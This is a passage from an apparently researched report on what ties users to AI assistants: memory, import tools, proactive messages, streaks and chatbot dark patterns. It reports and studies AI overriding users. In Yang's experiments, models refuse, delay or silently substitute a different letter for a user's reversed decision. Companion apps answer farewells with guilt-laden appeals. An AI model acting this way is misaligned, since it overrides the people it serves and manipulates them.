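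In autumn 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group in Washington, released Selective Memory, a tool that helps people decide which chats to take to a new assistant. According to *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026), a user downloads her chat history from ChatGPT or Claude and opens the file with the program on her own computer. The program flags conversations with keywords and patterns that suggest sensitive subjects such as health, money or location. She decides which ones to keep and what to black out, then saves a clean file for her new assistant. The file is most useful to people moving to Gemini or Meta AI, which both import chats, because Claude accepts a memory summary instead.

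CDT intends the tool as a demonstration for AI companies. Using it requires installing Python and going through conversations one at a time. Going through 1,000 old chats at ten seconds each would take almost three hours. At $15 an hour, that time is worth about $42, more than the $36 the user in the worked example stood to gain. Taking care over privacy can therefore cancel out most of the time an import tool saves.

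A common file format would make it easier to switch assistants. The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI), which promotes data portability, has written one for conversations that covers messages, context and metadata (DTI, *AI & Data Portability*). Companies have more reason to help users arrive than to help them leave. Tech and Social Cohesion names Google, Meta and Anthropic as accepting imports, and all three want to win users from ChatGPT. DTI's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) welcomes the new tools but warns that companies may go back to using people's data to lock them in, because it is profitable. *The Future of Personal AI*, from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, gives a reason for this concern: lasting advantage, it argues, increasingly comes from knowing individual users well and not from network size alone.

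### Did people switch once they could take their memories?

Anthropic's and Google's pages don't give figures for how many people have used the import tools. The closest thing to a measurement of switching comes from "QuitGPT", a boycott of ChatGPT that critics called for after OpenAI made a deal with the US Department of Defense in late February 2026. EMARKETER reports that ChatGPT's daily uninstall rate tripled within a month and that Claude became the most downloaded iPhone app in the US and Canada. In Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum* (2026), Daniel McCarthy, one of Cohen's co-authors, says that millions of users moved toward Claude. OpenAI's total active users stayed about flat immediately afterward, which he attributes to the attention the dispute brought to assistants in general.

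The boycott shows that large numbers of people can switch assistants within days when they have a strong reason. This is evidence against strong user-level lock-in, at least for people who care about the issue. It shows little about how much import tools helped, because Claude's appeared in the same days as the boycott, and people angry enough to delete ChatGPT might well have put up with four hours of re-teaching a new assistant without one.

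Google's import tool offers a better chance to measure the effect because at launch it was unavailable in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK, even though privacy law there gives people a right to obtain and reuse their data. If imports matter, the rate at which ChatGPT users moved to Gemini should have risen more in the United States than in Europe after March 2026. But free users in Europe were also due to get Gemini's memory of past chats later than people elsewhere, so a gap might come from Gemini being less useful there. Google could avoid this problem by showing the import option to a random half of its new users and counting how many in each half were still using Gemini three months later.

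## Does persistent memory tie users to one assistant?

How an assistant stores what it has learned about a user partly determines what she loses by leaving. A short list of notes is easy to copy into a rival assistant, but a profile that the assistant keeps rebuilding from years of conversations is harder to move. Companies use three storage methods, often in combination.

### Notes, search and synthesis

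The simplest method is a list of saved facts. A ChatGPT user can ask for an entry ("remember that I'm allergic to nuts"), or the model can add one when a detail looks useful. The user can read the list in her settings and delete any item. The list is separate from the chats, so if she deletes a conversation about an illness, the note about it stays until she deletes that too, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024).

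Search over past chats needs no entries. When a Claude user asks what she decided about her kitchen, Claude searches her old conversations and answers from the relevant passages. She can see the search happening, and the answer links to the chats it drew on. Once she deletes a chat, the search can't find it.

In background synthesis, a separate process reads many conversations and writes a profile. OpenAI introduced its version, called dreaming, in April 2025 to supplement the saved list, and in June 2026 it released a new version meant to work as the whole memory system. The process also revises its notes, so a note about a trip planned for July becomes one about a trip taken in July.

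| Method | Who writes it | What the user can see and change | What remains after she deletes a chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's saved memories | The model, with or without a request | The full list; she can delete any entry | The entry |
| Claude's topic entries (since July 2026) | The model, with or without a request | Every topic; she can edit or delete each one | The entry |
| Claude's search over past chats | Nobody | The searches and links to the chats used | Nothing to search |
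| ChatGPT's dreaming | A background process | A summary she can correct, which may omit details | Anything also present in the summary, other chats, files or connected apps |

The "Don't mention this again" option in ChatGPT's summary only reduces future mentions and does not delete the source, according to OpenAI. To delete a fact, a user must remove it everywhere it appears, and the change can take time to spread.

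Most companies now agree that an assistant should remember its users, but they have not converged on how. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved in opposite directions. Until July 2026, Claude summarized a user's chats every 24 hours, and deleting a chat took it out of the summary. Claude now writes separate entries during conversations. Users can now edit each entry, but Anthropic says the entries stay when the user deletes the chat. OpenAI went from a list of memories to a synthesized profile.

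### How memory became standard

OpenAI began testing memory with a small group of ChatGPT users in February 2024 and extended it to all its main plans by September. Users could turn it off from the start, and the main later change was in how much of their chat history it used. In April 2025 ChatGPT began drawing on all past chats for paying users, and in June free users got a lighter version that covered recent chats.

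Google started more cautiously, with a Saved Info feature in late 2024 that kept what users asked Gemini to remember (Android Central, *Gemini app's 'personal context' uses your old chats for future, personalized answers*). Less than a year later, Gemini was learning from past chats by default. By January 2025, Meta AI could pick up details from context, at first only in the US and Canada (Silicon Republic, *Meta AI can now remember details from your chats*, 2025). In April 2025, Microsoft promised in *Your AI Companion* that Copilot would remember conversations "with your permission" and that users could opt out entirely.

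Claude made the clearest move from opt-in to default memory. In August 2025 it could search old chats only when a user told it to, and an Anthropic spokesperson said it would not build a user profile (BGR's *Claude AI Can Now Search And Reference Past Conversations*). In September Anthropic introduced memory for workplace teams. *Bringing memory to teams at work* called the feature "fully optional" and told people to enable it in their settings. VentureBeat contrasted this opt-in design with ChatGPT and Gemini. Memory reached the Max plan in October 2025 and free users in March 2026, and by August 2026 it was on by default for all individual plans (Anthropic's *Release notes*).

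Anthropic may have been following its competitors, much as typewriter makers adopted QWERTY to match other makers. But it had also said in 2025 that it would expand memory in phases as it tested the feature, so it may instead have planned to turn memory on all along.

Anthropic did the opposite for organizations. The organization-wide switch was on by default in the older memory system and is off by default in the new one. So an AI company can still reverse this default, at least for customers whose administrators watch such settings closely.

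Earlier choices also carried over into the newer features. People who had already opted out of ChatGPT's memory stayed out when it expanded in April 2025. *OpenAI brings longer-term memory feature to free ChatGPT users*, in The Decoder, reports that in June, free users outside Europe who had memory on received the new version automatically. Someone who had accepted a short list of saved notes in 2024, perhaps by doing nothing, now had an assistant that read her recent chats, and OpenAI did not ask her again. Neowin reported that free users in the EEA, the UK and Switzerland got a prompt instead and had to turn the feature on. OpenAI could compare the share of these users who agreed with the share elsewhere who kept the setting, to see how much of memory's use comes from the preset.

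### What ChatGPT wrote down

The best evidence on what an assistant stores comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which studied 80 ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States. The users requested copies of their conversations under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and shared them with the researchers. All had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. Sixty-five had saved memories, 2,050 in total, or an average of about 32 each.

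ChatGPT wrote 96% of these entries without a detected request, and only 25 people had ever asked for a memory. The researchers searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember", "store" or "forget", so they would have missed a request like "from now on, call me Sam". Even if they missed as many requests as they found, ChatGPT would still have written 92% of the entries without being asked.

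About 28% of the entries contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, such as names. About 7% contained data in the law's specially protected categories, most often health. Roughly a third of the participants had health information in their stored memories. Just over half the entries described something psychological, such as an emotion, a wish or a belief. One recorded a user's fear of failure in major career decisions.

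OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information unless the user asked it to. About 143 of the 2,050 entries (7%) were sensitive, but only 84 entries of any kind followed a detected request, so at least about 59 sensitive entries apparently did not. That count is rough because GPT-4o labeled the entries. In a sample of 100 entries, its labels matched human reviewers' labels 74% of the time on average, while two human reviewers agreed with each other 88% of the time.

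The notes were mostly accurate. Dash and colleagues found that 84% were based directly on what the user had said. The other entries, about five per person, had no such basis, and users may not know they exist. The study covers only saved memories. Dreaming relies less on explicit requests, so the share of remembered material that nobody asked ChatGPT to keep has probably grown since.

### An old picture of the user

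Memory can also make it harder for a user to change her mind. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) uses the term "relational schema lock-in" for cases where an assistant's accumulated understanding of a user overrides her current instruction without her permission. This differs from lock-in to a product, since she may still be free to switch assistants.

Yang collected 118 public reports of related behavior from forums, social media and app reviews. In one, a user asked for a last image prompt, and the assistant refused because he had already announced several "final" attempts that day. In another, an assistant declined a technical request, citing the user's earlier, unrelated remark about sleeping badly. People post the striking cases, so these reports don't show how common the behavior is.

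A controlled test with six models gives firmer evidence. In each run, a simulated executive spent ten rounds discussing with the model whether it had been right to remove a senior employee, Alex. The executive then reversed course without giving a reason, for example by asking for an email offering Alex the job back after a conversation that favored the removal. In a second scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep her company private and asked for an email telling the board.

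| Model | Wrote the message about Alex (of 45 runs) | Of those, contained changes nobody requested | Carried out the founder's decision (of 15 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 for the founder) | 45 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 | 8 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 | 29 | 1 |
| GLM-5 | 34 | 13 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

When Yang gave five of the models the same requests about Alex with no prior conversation, they wrote all 130 messages, so the conversation history caused the resistance. Most of the unrequested changes were additions such as apologies, but in the founder scenario, 36 of the 90 responses were emails that paused or delayed the stock market listing the founder had decided to drop. In another 45, the models withheld the email.

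Some of this resembles what a careful colleague would do. In 38 of the 41 cases where Claude failed to deliver, it asked the executive to explain or reconsider, which is reasonable when someone reverses a serious decision without explanation. Replacing the decision inside the email is much harder to defend.

Yang then tested how these responses affect people. In July 2026, 360 American adults played investors who had put $10,000 into a startup and had worked with an assistant on a letter urging others to invest. In the story, the lead investor then pulled out $6,000. Every participant chose to withdraw and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. Yang had scripted all the assistant's replies and randomly assigned each person to one of six versions.

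| Assistant's response | Sent any letter | Sent the cancellation they had asked for | Favored suspension at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88.3% | 88.3% | 43.3% |
| Reopened the decision, citing the user's own earlier reason | 46.8% | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| Reopened the decision without citing it | 55.0% | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Asked whether the user wanted its view first | 60.7% | 60.7% | 57.4% |
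| Openly resisted, citing the shared history | 59.6% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Silently wrote a letter that only suspended the investment | 86.7% | 11.7% | 70.0% |

Open resistance stopped many people from sending anything, but the letters people sent all did what they had asked. Silent substitution barely changed how many people finished the task, but 45 of the 60 people in that group sent a letter that did something other than what they had asked. Eleven of those 45 still said afterward that they wanted to cancel. On average, the group rated the assistant no more inclined to question their decision than people who got the right letter did.

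The scenario made it easy for participants to waver. Even when the assistant obeyed, 43% of them ended up favoring suspension, so many of those who sent the substituted letter may have been content with it. Participants also couldn't edit the letter, only approve it, request changes or hold it.

The experiment provides weaker evidence about memory than its title suggests. Citing the shared history did not reduce sending detectably more than reopening the decision without mentioning that history, so the interruption itself may explain most of the drop. The history also came from one long interaction. Yang thinks memory carried between separate chats would plausibly have the same effect, but has not tested this.

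If an assistant relies on outdated information about a user, the effect on loyalty could go either way. A user whose assistant keeps basing its answers on last year's plans has a good reason to start fresh with another one. One engineering student in Yang's collection reported that an assistant refused a request from an established account, then helped in detail in a signed-out session. But people won't leave over outdated information they don't notice the assistant using, and if they import their memories into a new assistant, they may bring that information with them.

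### The argument that memory is a stronger tie

Dorri and Zwick (2025) argue in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* that memory gives a company a kind of power that other customer data does not. Two people who know each other both forget, which helps them forgive and change, but an assistant can keep the whole record while the user forgets most of it. They define memory power asymmetry as the imbalance that arises when one side is much better able to record, retain, retrieve and combine their shared history, and can use it selectively.

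An assistant's memory could give the company power over a user in four ways. The company could choose which past episodes to bring up, and its version of events could become the authoritative one. The user could come to depend on the assistant to know her own past, and the record could accumulate her weak points. For example, a financial assistant might remind a user that she regretted her impulsive purchases last January. The reminder may help her, but it also gives the assistant the role of recounting her past.

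On this account, the imbalance grows with every conversation and every new part of life that a user discusses with the same assistant. A shop's purchase records usually cover one kind of activity, but a user may tell one assistant about their job, debts and health, and the assistant may connect them.

Dorri and Zwick offer propositions but no data. They predict, for example, that the effects will be stronger in long, high-stakes relationships, and weaker where users can see and delete what the system keeps or where the law guarantees portability. Researchers could test each of these predictions.

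The part of their argument that matters most for switching is the condition that the user cannot reconstruct the history without the assistant's help. Participants in Dash and colleagues' study obtained their histories by asking for them. Few people would read through thousands of old messages, but a rival assistant can. An export therefore does little to correct the imbalance between a person and a company, but it does a good deal to correct the imbalance between two companies, which matters more to someone deciding whether to leave.

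### Why the tie may be weak

A stored profile is usually short. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes Claude's memory as a list of short files that the user can open and edit. The average participant had 32 ChatGPT notes, and if each were about as long as the 13-word note on fear of failure, they would total just over 400 words. Import tools take advantage of this by first asking the old assistant to write out the whole profile.

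A rival may not need the notes if it has the conversations. Dash and colleagues used openly available models to recreate ChatGPT's notes from the conversations, and the results were about 60% similar in meaning to the originals. Some of an assistant's information also comes from outside sources. ChatGPT can draw on a connected Gmail account, for instance, and a user can connect the same account to another assistant that supports it.

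Memory also goes out of date, which can make an assistant worse than one that knows nothing about the user. OpenAI says saved memories tend to become incorrect or irrelevant. In its example, a user at home in California asks for takeout and gets suggestions in Singapore, where she had traveled earlier. Thurrott quotes the company as saying that entries could also contradict one another.

Decay limits how much history can hold someone. Suppose an assistant learns *a* useful facts a month and a share *d* of its store goes out of date each month. After *t* months it holds

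(a / d) × (1 − (1 − d)^t)

useful facts. With 10 new facts a month and a tenth of the store going stale, the total levels off at 100, however long the user stays. A new assistant starting from nothing would have half of that after about seven months. The numbers are invented, but any steady rate of decay produces a ceiling.

Dreaming is meant to slow that decay. If it cut the monthly loss from 10% to 2%, the ceiling would rise to 500 facts, and a new assistant would need almost three years to get halfway. Better memory would then improve the product and make it harder to leave. The profile would also be harder to copy, because OpenAI's summary may leave out details that ChatGPT can still draw on from the chats. Someone leaving ChatGPT would need to take her whole chat archive to get the same benefit elsewhere.

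Companies are also attaching other features to memory. Claude's monthly recap, which shows users how they have spent their time with Claude, works only when memory is on. Since August 2026, Claude has used one memory for both chat and Cowork, its agent for longer tasks, when Cowork runs in the cloud. Users who turn memory off now lose more than they would have a year ago, and Anthropic would have more to rebuild if it withdrew the feature.

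### Does memory keep people from leaving?

The companies say memory becomes more valuable with use. OpenAI told users in April 2025 that "the more you use ChatGPT, the more useful it becomes", which is Arthur's increasing return within a single account. But the launch announcements from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft include no figures on whether people with memory on come back more often or cancel less. OpenAI's published tests of dreaming measure whether ChatGPT recalls facts, follows preferences and keeps up with the passage of time. Dash and colleagues studied what the notes contain and Yang studied single tasks, so neither measured whether people stay with an assistant.

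Usage data from outside the companies is hard to interpret because Claude's memory reached free users on March 2, 2026, within days of the ChatGPT boycott and the arrival of Claude's import tool. Any of the three could explain a change in how long Claude's users stayed that spring.

The June 2025 rollout of ChatGPT's new memory to free users allows a cleaner comparison, because free users in Europe had to opt in while those elsewhere got it automatically. If memory keeps users from leaving, the share of free users who stayed should have risen more outside Europe over the following months. The difference might be small, because free users' memory covered only recent chats at the time.

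A company could test directly whether memory ties users to its assistant by withholding it from a random group of new users for a year and comparing how many people in each group keep using the assistant. If memory ties people more closely as it accumulates, the gap between the groups should still be widening after twelve months. If the benefit levels off, most of the gap should appear in the first few months.

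## Do proactive messages and streaks bring people back to assistants?

Memory gives people a reason to stay with an assistant they already use, while proactive messages and streaks affect whether they open the app on a given day. Companies that run feed-based apps have used both for years to increase return visits. AI companies have adopted proactive messages, but most have so far not adopted streaks.

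### What the companies have launched

ChatGPT Pulse, the morning briefing that OpenAI offered Pro subscribers from September 2025 until June 2026, was ChatGPT's most feed-like feature. Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Feature Offers Users a Personalized Daily Briefing* (2025) reported that users would get five to ten visual cards a day, each "possibly an excuse to begin a conversation". OpenAI showed the technology newsletter Platformer cards about Halloween costumes and pescatarian dishes at a restaurant where the user had an upcoming dinner.

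In *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), OpenAI promises not to keep users scrolling, and the day's cards end with "That's all for today" instead of continuing like a feed. But each card disappeared after a day unless the user saved it or asked a question about it, so anyone who skipped a day missed that day's cards.

Pulse ran every night, even if nothing in the user's life had changed. It required memory to be on, but it could not access Gmail or Google Calendar until the user allowed it. To turn Pulse off, the user had to find a switch called "Reference memories" in the suggestions settings. A more obvious switch, "Show Pulse in new chats", only removed it from the main screen.

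OpenAI had planned to bring Pulse to everyone but shut it down instead. It said that proactive features are most useful when the user can steer them, and that it had seen strong engagement with scheduled tasks, which users set up themselves. Its notice gives no figures. Similarly, many of the college students who tested Pulse before its launch found it useful only after they started telling ChatGPT what they wanted to see.

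Custom chatbots made with Meta's AI Studio would message users unprompted to follow up on old conversations, according to a contractor's training documents reported by Business Insider in July 2025. The documents gave the aim as better re-engagement and retention. In one example, a bot devoted to film music wished the user a harmonious day and asked whether they had found any new favorite soundtracks. Meta said that a bot could send these messages only if the user had sent it at least five messages in the previous 14 days, and that it would stop after one unanswered message.

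OpenAI's dots, agents that keep working between conversations, respond more to events than to a schedule. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a price cut on a recently bought television, checks the store's price-match policy and prepares a refund request for the user to approve. Since late October, dots have also been able to text Pro users in the United States who set up the beta feature.

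Individuals still have to create a dot, but OpenAI has changed the default on Enterprise plans. Dots were off by default there at the launch in September 2026 and on by default nine weeks later.

Meta launched its agent, Muse, three weeks before dots. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". Muse is for adults only, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts within a month and a half.

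| Feature | What sets it off | What the user does first | How the user stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse (closed) | Research every night | Subscribes to Pro and has memory on | A switch in the personalization settings |
| Meta's follow-up messages | A pause after at least five messages in 14 days | Starts a chat with the bot | Does not reply, or mutes the chat |
| Dots | Events that bear on the user's goals and connected apps | Creates a dot; sets up texting separately | The dot's task controls; muting its texts |
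| Muse | The user's goals | Sets up an account | The phone's notification settings, at least |

Cost has slowed the spread of this kind of default. A push notification costs almost nothing to send, so feed companies could send them to everybody, but an agent that researches all night uses computing power even if nobody reads the result. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this as one reason for starting dots on the Pro plan. In December OpenAI extended them to the $20 Plus plan, crediting more efficient models. But *Meta launches Muse personal AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes Muse as free, as an app and as a chatbot inside Meta's services, so a company with enough advertising revenue can already absorb the cost. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presents the December expansion as a move against Meta. If that is right,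 each company's launch gives the other a reason to make its agent more widely available, much as TikTok's feed did for YouTube and Instagram.

### The phone as a second gate

Apple's and Google's operating systems control whether an app's notifications reach the screen, and users can block them in the phone's settings regardless of the app's own settings. Since Android 13 in 2022, both companies have required newly installed apps to ask permission before sending notifications, and on Android an app cannot ask again after two refusals. Google let many existing apps keep their permission when a phone upgraded, so the change spread only as people bought phones and installed apps.

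Accengage, which sells notification software, reported in 2018 that a typical app could send notifications to 91% of its Android users and 44% of its iPhone users. Batch, another such company, later put the Android figure at about 67%, down from about 85% before the new rule requiring apps to ask permission took hold. By those figures, nearly one in five Android users had been getting a typical app's notifications only because nobody had asked them. The real share may be higher, since many phones still ran older versions of Android when Batch counted. Most Android users still agreed to notifications, whereas most iPhone users refused tracking when Apple made apps ask.

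The newest proactive messages can bypass an AI app's notification permission. A dot's texts arrive through iMessage or RCS, the messaging systems built into phones, and Meta's bots write inside Messenger, WhatsApp and Instagram. People keep notifications on in those apps because their friends and families write there, so someone who would refuse notifications from an AI app can still be notified of its messages and has to mute the conversation to stop that. OpenAI requires each user to turn on texting first, but Meta's follow-up messages needed no such step.

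Companies have also withdrawn proactive features voluntarily. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) brings up Clippy in its coverage of Pulse. Clippy was the animated paper clip that Microsoft added to Office 97 to offer unsolicited help. Microsoft turned it off by default in 2001 and removed it in 2007. Users had complained about it for years, and no revenue depended on it.

### Do notifications build a habit?

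Researchers can easily measure the effect of a single notification by randomizing each day whether an app sends one. Niranjan Bidargaddi and colleagues (2018) did this for 89 days with 1,255 users of a health app. People were 3.9% more likely to open the app in the 24 hours after a notification than after none. If 30 people in 100 would have opened it anyway, a notification would lead about one more person to open it.

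The effect can also wear off. Predrag Klasnja and colleagues (2019) sent walking suggestions at random moments to 44 adults over six weeks. On average, a suggestion increased steps in the next half hour by 24%, but the effect faded over the study.

At Duolingo, Kevin Yancey and Burr Settles (2020) built a system that chose the wording of each practice reminder and avoided messages the user had seen recently. Compared with Duolingo's existing method, it raised daily users by 0.5% and new-user retention by 2%. Those gains matter to a company with tens of millions of users, but the better reminders changed very few people's behavior.

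Most phone use starts without any prompt. Maxi Heitmayer and Saadi Lahlou (2021) had 37 people wear small cameras and found that they began 89% of their phone interactions themselves. In an experiment by Cynthia Dekker and colleagues, people who turned off notifications for a week spent no less time on their phones and checked them no less often.

This leaves the same ambiguity as Meta's 2020 experiment with the chronological feed. Notifications may never have mattered much, or they may have taught people years ago to check their phones, and the habit may now continue without them (hysteresis). A week without notifications can't distinguish the two. Assistants are new enough that a company could still compare new users who have never had proactive messages with those who got them from the first day.

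Fewer messages may suit users better than none. Nicholas Fitz and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 237 people to two weeks of getting their notifications as usual, in hourly batches, in three batches a day or not at all. Those who got three batches a day felt more attentive and more in control of their phones. Those who got none reported few benefits and more anxiety about missing something. A single morning briefing such as Pulse is closer to the batches than to the usual stream.

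### When a message is worth having

Fidji Simo, who ran the Facebook app before she joined OpenAI, makes the main case for proactive assistants in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*. She writes that in a chat, users have to give specific instructions and understand what the AI can do. Axios made a similar point about beginners, who often don't know what to type. An assistant that offers help first is most valuable to beginners. Simo compared such an assistant to the personal staff that only wealthy people could afford.

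Evidence from medicine suggests that a timely message can help. A 2013 Cochrane review pooled trials of text reminders for appointments and found that patients who got one were about 14% more likely to attend than those who got none. The patients had made the appointments themselves and would generally have wanted to keep them.

Some users want the same from assistants. In *Feature request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, Menshu asked for the assistant to start chats at the right moment, along with quiet hours, frequency limits and an off switch. A respondent agreed that such messages "can get annoying if they're not handled carefully".

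One way to judge a proactive message is whether it benefits the user without her opening the app. A patient benefits just from reading "Appointment at 3 pm tomorrow", as does a user who learns that her television is now $300 cheaper. A question about her favorite soundtracks doesn't benefit her unless she answers it. Companies count a return visit the same way either way, so no one can tell from their usage figures which kind of message brought someone back.

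Useful messages can also make it harder to switch assistants, while useless ones don't. Suppose a dot watches a user's internet bill, looks for apartments and tracks refunds. If she moves to another assistant, she has to describe each job again, reconnect each app and decide again what the new agent may do on its own. Tools that import memories and chats don't do this for her. She might put off switching while the dot is halfway through finding her a home, but its soundtrack questions wouldn't give her a reason to stay.

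### Appeals when users say goodbye

Companion apps also try to keep users from ending a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues studied how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. They used GPT-4o to play the user and collected 1,200 replies, 200 from each app.

Five of the six apps used emotional appeals, in 37% of their replies on average. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 27% on Character.AI and 14% on Chai. The sixth app, the mental-wellness service Flourish, used none. About a third of the appeals suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and 21% implied that the user was neglecting the chatbot. Others hinted at something the user would miss or described holding the user back. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) describes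 an app called Cute AI whose character begged a user not to "leave cruelly".

The differences between apps matter because the apps run on similar language models. A chatbot could pick up clinging farewells from fiction in its training data without anyone at the company intending it, but Flourish's record shows that a company can prevent them.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the appeals on 3,300 American adults in four experiments. People chatted with a companion, said goodbye, and got either a plain farewell or an emotional appeal. The appeals raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The increase is so large partly because people who got a plain farewell had little reason to keep writing. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra messages.

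In the last experiment, the same appeals made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, and needy and coercive wording had the strongest effects. An appeal that prolongs a chat may therefore make a customer leave sooner. A company that chooses designs by short tests would see the longer chats but miss any later departures, as feed companies did with notifications. However, the experiment measured intention to quit with a survey question, and lonely users who have talked to the same character for a year may react differently from people new to it.

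### How a streak works

A streak adds a penalty for missing a day. Suppose a language lesson is worth *v* to someone and costs her *c* in effort. Without a streak, she does it on days when

v > c.

With a streak of *n* days on display, skipping also means losing the count. If that loss feels as bad as L(n), she does the lesson when

v + L(n) > c.

Because of loss aversion, L, the felt loss from breaking the streak, can be large, and it grows with the streak's length. On a tired evening when the lesson is worth 2 to her and the effort is 3, she would normally skip it, but she does it if losing a 200-day streak would feel like a loss of 5. If she misses a day anyway, L falls to zero, and the streak gives her no reason to do the lesson on the next tired evening. The formula predicts strong loyalty until the streak breaks and a high risk of quitting afterward.

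Jackie Silverman and Alixandra Barasch ran seven studies on streaks, published as *On or Off Track* (2023). They showed people logs of their own activity that displayed either an intact or a broken streak. People who saw an intact streak were more likely to continue, even when people had done the same things. Broken streaks discouraged people more when they blamed themselves for the break, and less when they could repair it. Silverman and Barasch conclude that keeping a streak becomes a goal of its own, separate from the reason for the activity.

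Duolingo's tests suggest that making streaks easier to keep brings more people back. Learners who could protect their streak over a weekend were 4% more likely to return a week later and 5% less likely to lose the streak. Letting people hold two "streak freezes", which each cover a missed day, instead of one raised the number of daily learners by 0.38%. With 50 million daily users, that is about 190,000 people. Jackson Shuttleworth, who led the team responsible, said in 2024 that Duolingo had run more than 600 experiments on streaks in four years.

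Duolingo has also reported that learners with long streaks are much less likely to quit. That is weaker evidence because the learners who build long streaks are the keen ones. The tests avoid this problem and show much smaller effects.

To keep a Snapchat streak going, two friends must each send the other a photo or video within 24 hours. If either misses a day, both lose the count, so skipping also lets down a friend. The Children's Commissioner for England interviewed children aged 8 to 12 for *Life in Likes* (2018), and they talked about the pressure of keeping streaks going. Christa van Essen and Joris Van Ouytsel (2023) surveyed young adolescents and found that those who kept streaks reported more problematic phone use and more fear of missing out. However, adolescents who already worried about missing out may have been more drawn to streaks.

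The best evidence on removing a streak comes from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Until May 2016, profiles showed how many days in a row someone had contributed. GitHub then removed the counter without notice. *How Gamification Affects Software Developers* (Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs, 2021) found that many programmers abandoned long streaks afterward. Weekend work fell, and so did the number of days on which people made exactly one contribution, a sign that some had been working just to keep their streaks. Much of this behavior ended once the counter was gone, which suggests that the streak had built little lasting habit. GitHub could drop the feature more easily than Duolingo could, because its revenue didn't depend on daily visits.

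### Which assistants use streaks?

Streaks and similar rewards appear mostly in companion apps. Replika rewards users who log in on consecutive days, and they can spend the rewards on clothes for their companion, furniture for its room or changes to its personality. Talkie lets users collect cards of its characters. Among general assistants, Grok came closest to such a system in July 2025, when xAI added companions to it. One of them, Ani, had an affection score that rose as users talked to the character, and higher scores unlocked new behavior.

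ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot have no prominent streak feature. OpenAI's index of help articles, *ChatGPT*, lists flashcards, a study mode and scheduled tasks, but not streaks. This is only modest evidence, since an index could easily omit a small feature. ChatGPT's closest equivalent may be the profile page that OpenAI introduced in September 2026, which shows a user's activity and is private by default.

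Assistants may lack streaks for commercial reasons. A question asked only to save a streak mostly costs OpenAI money, unless the company can show an ad. Many people already have a reason to open the app every day, and a company selling a tool for work may not want a streak counter next to the chat box. Rewards for use also attract regulators, as TikTok found with its Lite app in 2024. A company could still add a streak to a study feature, where users know the idea from Duolingo.

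### Which feed designs have reached chatbots?

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms*, examined 17 services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, none of them a chatbot. In 2024 they opened accounts as a 17-year-old girl, used each service, stayed away for a week to see what messages arrived, and then returned. They found 583 instances of 63 designs, with twice as many instances on social media as on other platforms. They grouped the designs by whether they pressure, entice, trap or lull users into continuing.

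Joshi and colleagues, writing for the Center for Democracy and Technology, started from lists of manipulative designs in other products, kept those that could apply to chatbots and looked for examples. Their 37 patterns include some they had not yet seen in use, such as charging users to avoid losing a chatbot's memories, so the count reflects which patterns are possible more than which are common.

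| Design on large platforms | Counterpart in chatbots | Where it has appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite scroll | Answers that end with a question, an offer or a teaser | ChatGPT, Claude |
| Text filled in for the user | A predicted next message that the user accepts with one key | Codex, OpenAI's coding app |
| Notifications that draw people back | Messages the chatbot sends first | Meta's custom chatbots, dots |
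| Streaks and daily rewards | Rewards for logging in every day | Replika |
| Guilt on leaving, as when Booking.com asks "Is this goodbye?" | Emotional replies to a farewell | Companion apps |
| Content that expires | Cards that last one day | Pulse, until June 2026 |
| Autoplay | No close match | |
| Public counts of likes and followers | No close match in private chats | |

The feature in the first row is the most widespread and the hardest to judge. A follow-up question about a user's budget can improve the next answer. Joshi and colleagues are more critical of teasers, in which ChatGPT mentions that it has some information and offers to reveal it. They acknowledge that a chat is less passive than a feed, because the user has to reply before anything more appears. For the same reason, autoplay has no real counterpart in chat.

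Predicted messages weaken that safeguard. Since October 2026, Codex has suggested what a user might write next, and pressing Tab accepts the suggestion. According to OpenAI, the user still has to send the message, and the feature is on by default for the Pro subscribers in the test. It probably saves programmers time, but in a general chat app it would let people continue a conversation without thinking of anything to say.

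Even the break reminders that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2025 use a technique from older interfaces. Joshi and colleagues point out that "Keep chatting" is a large black button, while the option to stop is a small line of text reading "This was helpful". OpenAI could make the two equally prominent without removing any feature that people rely on.

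## What happens when an assistant's persona is changed or withdrawn?

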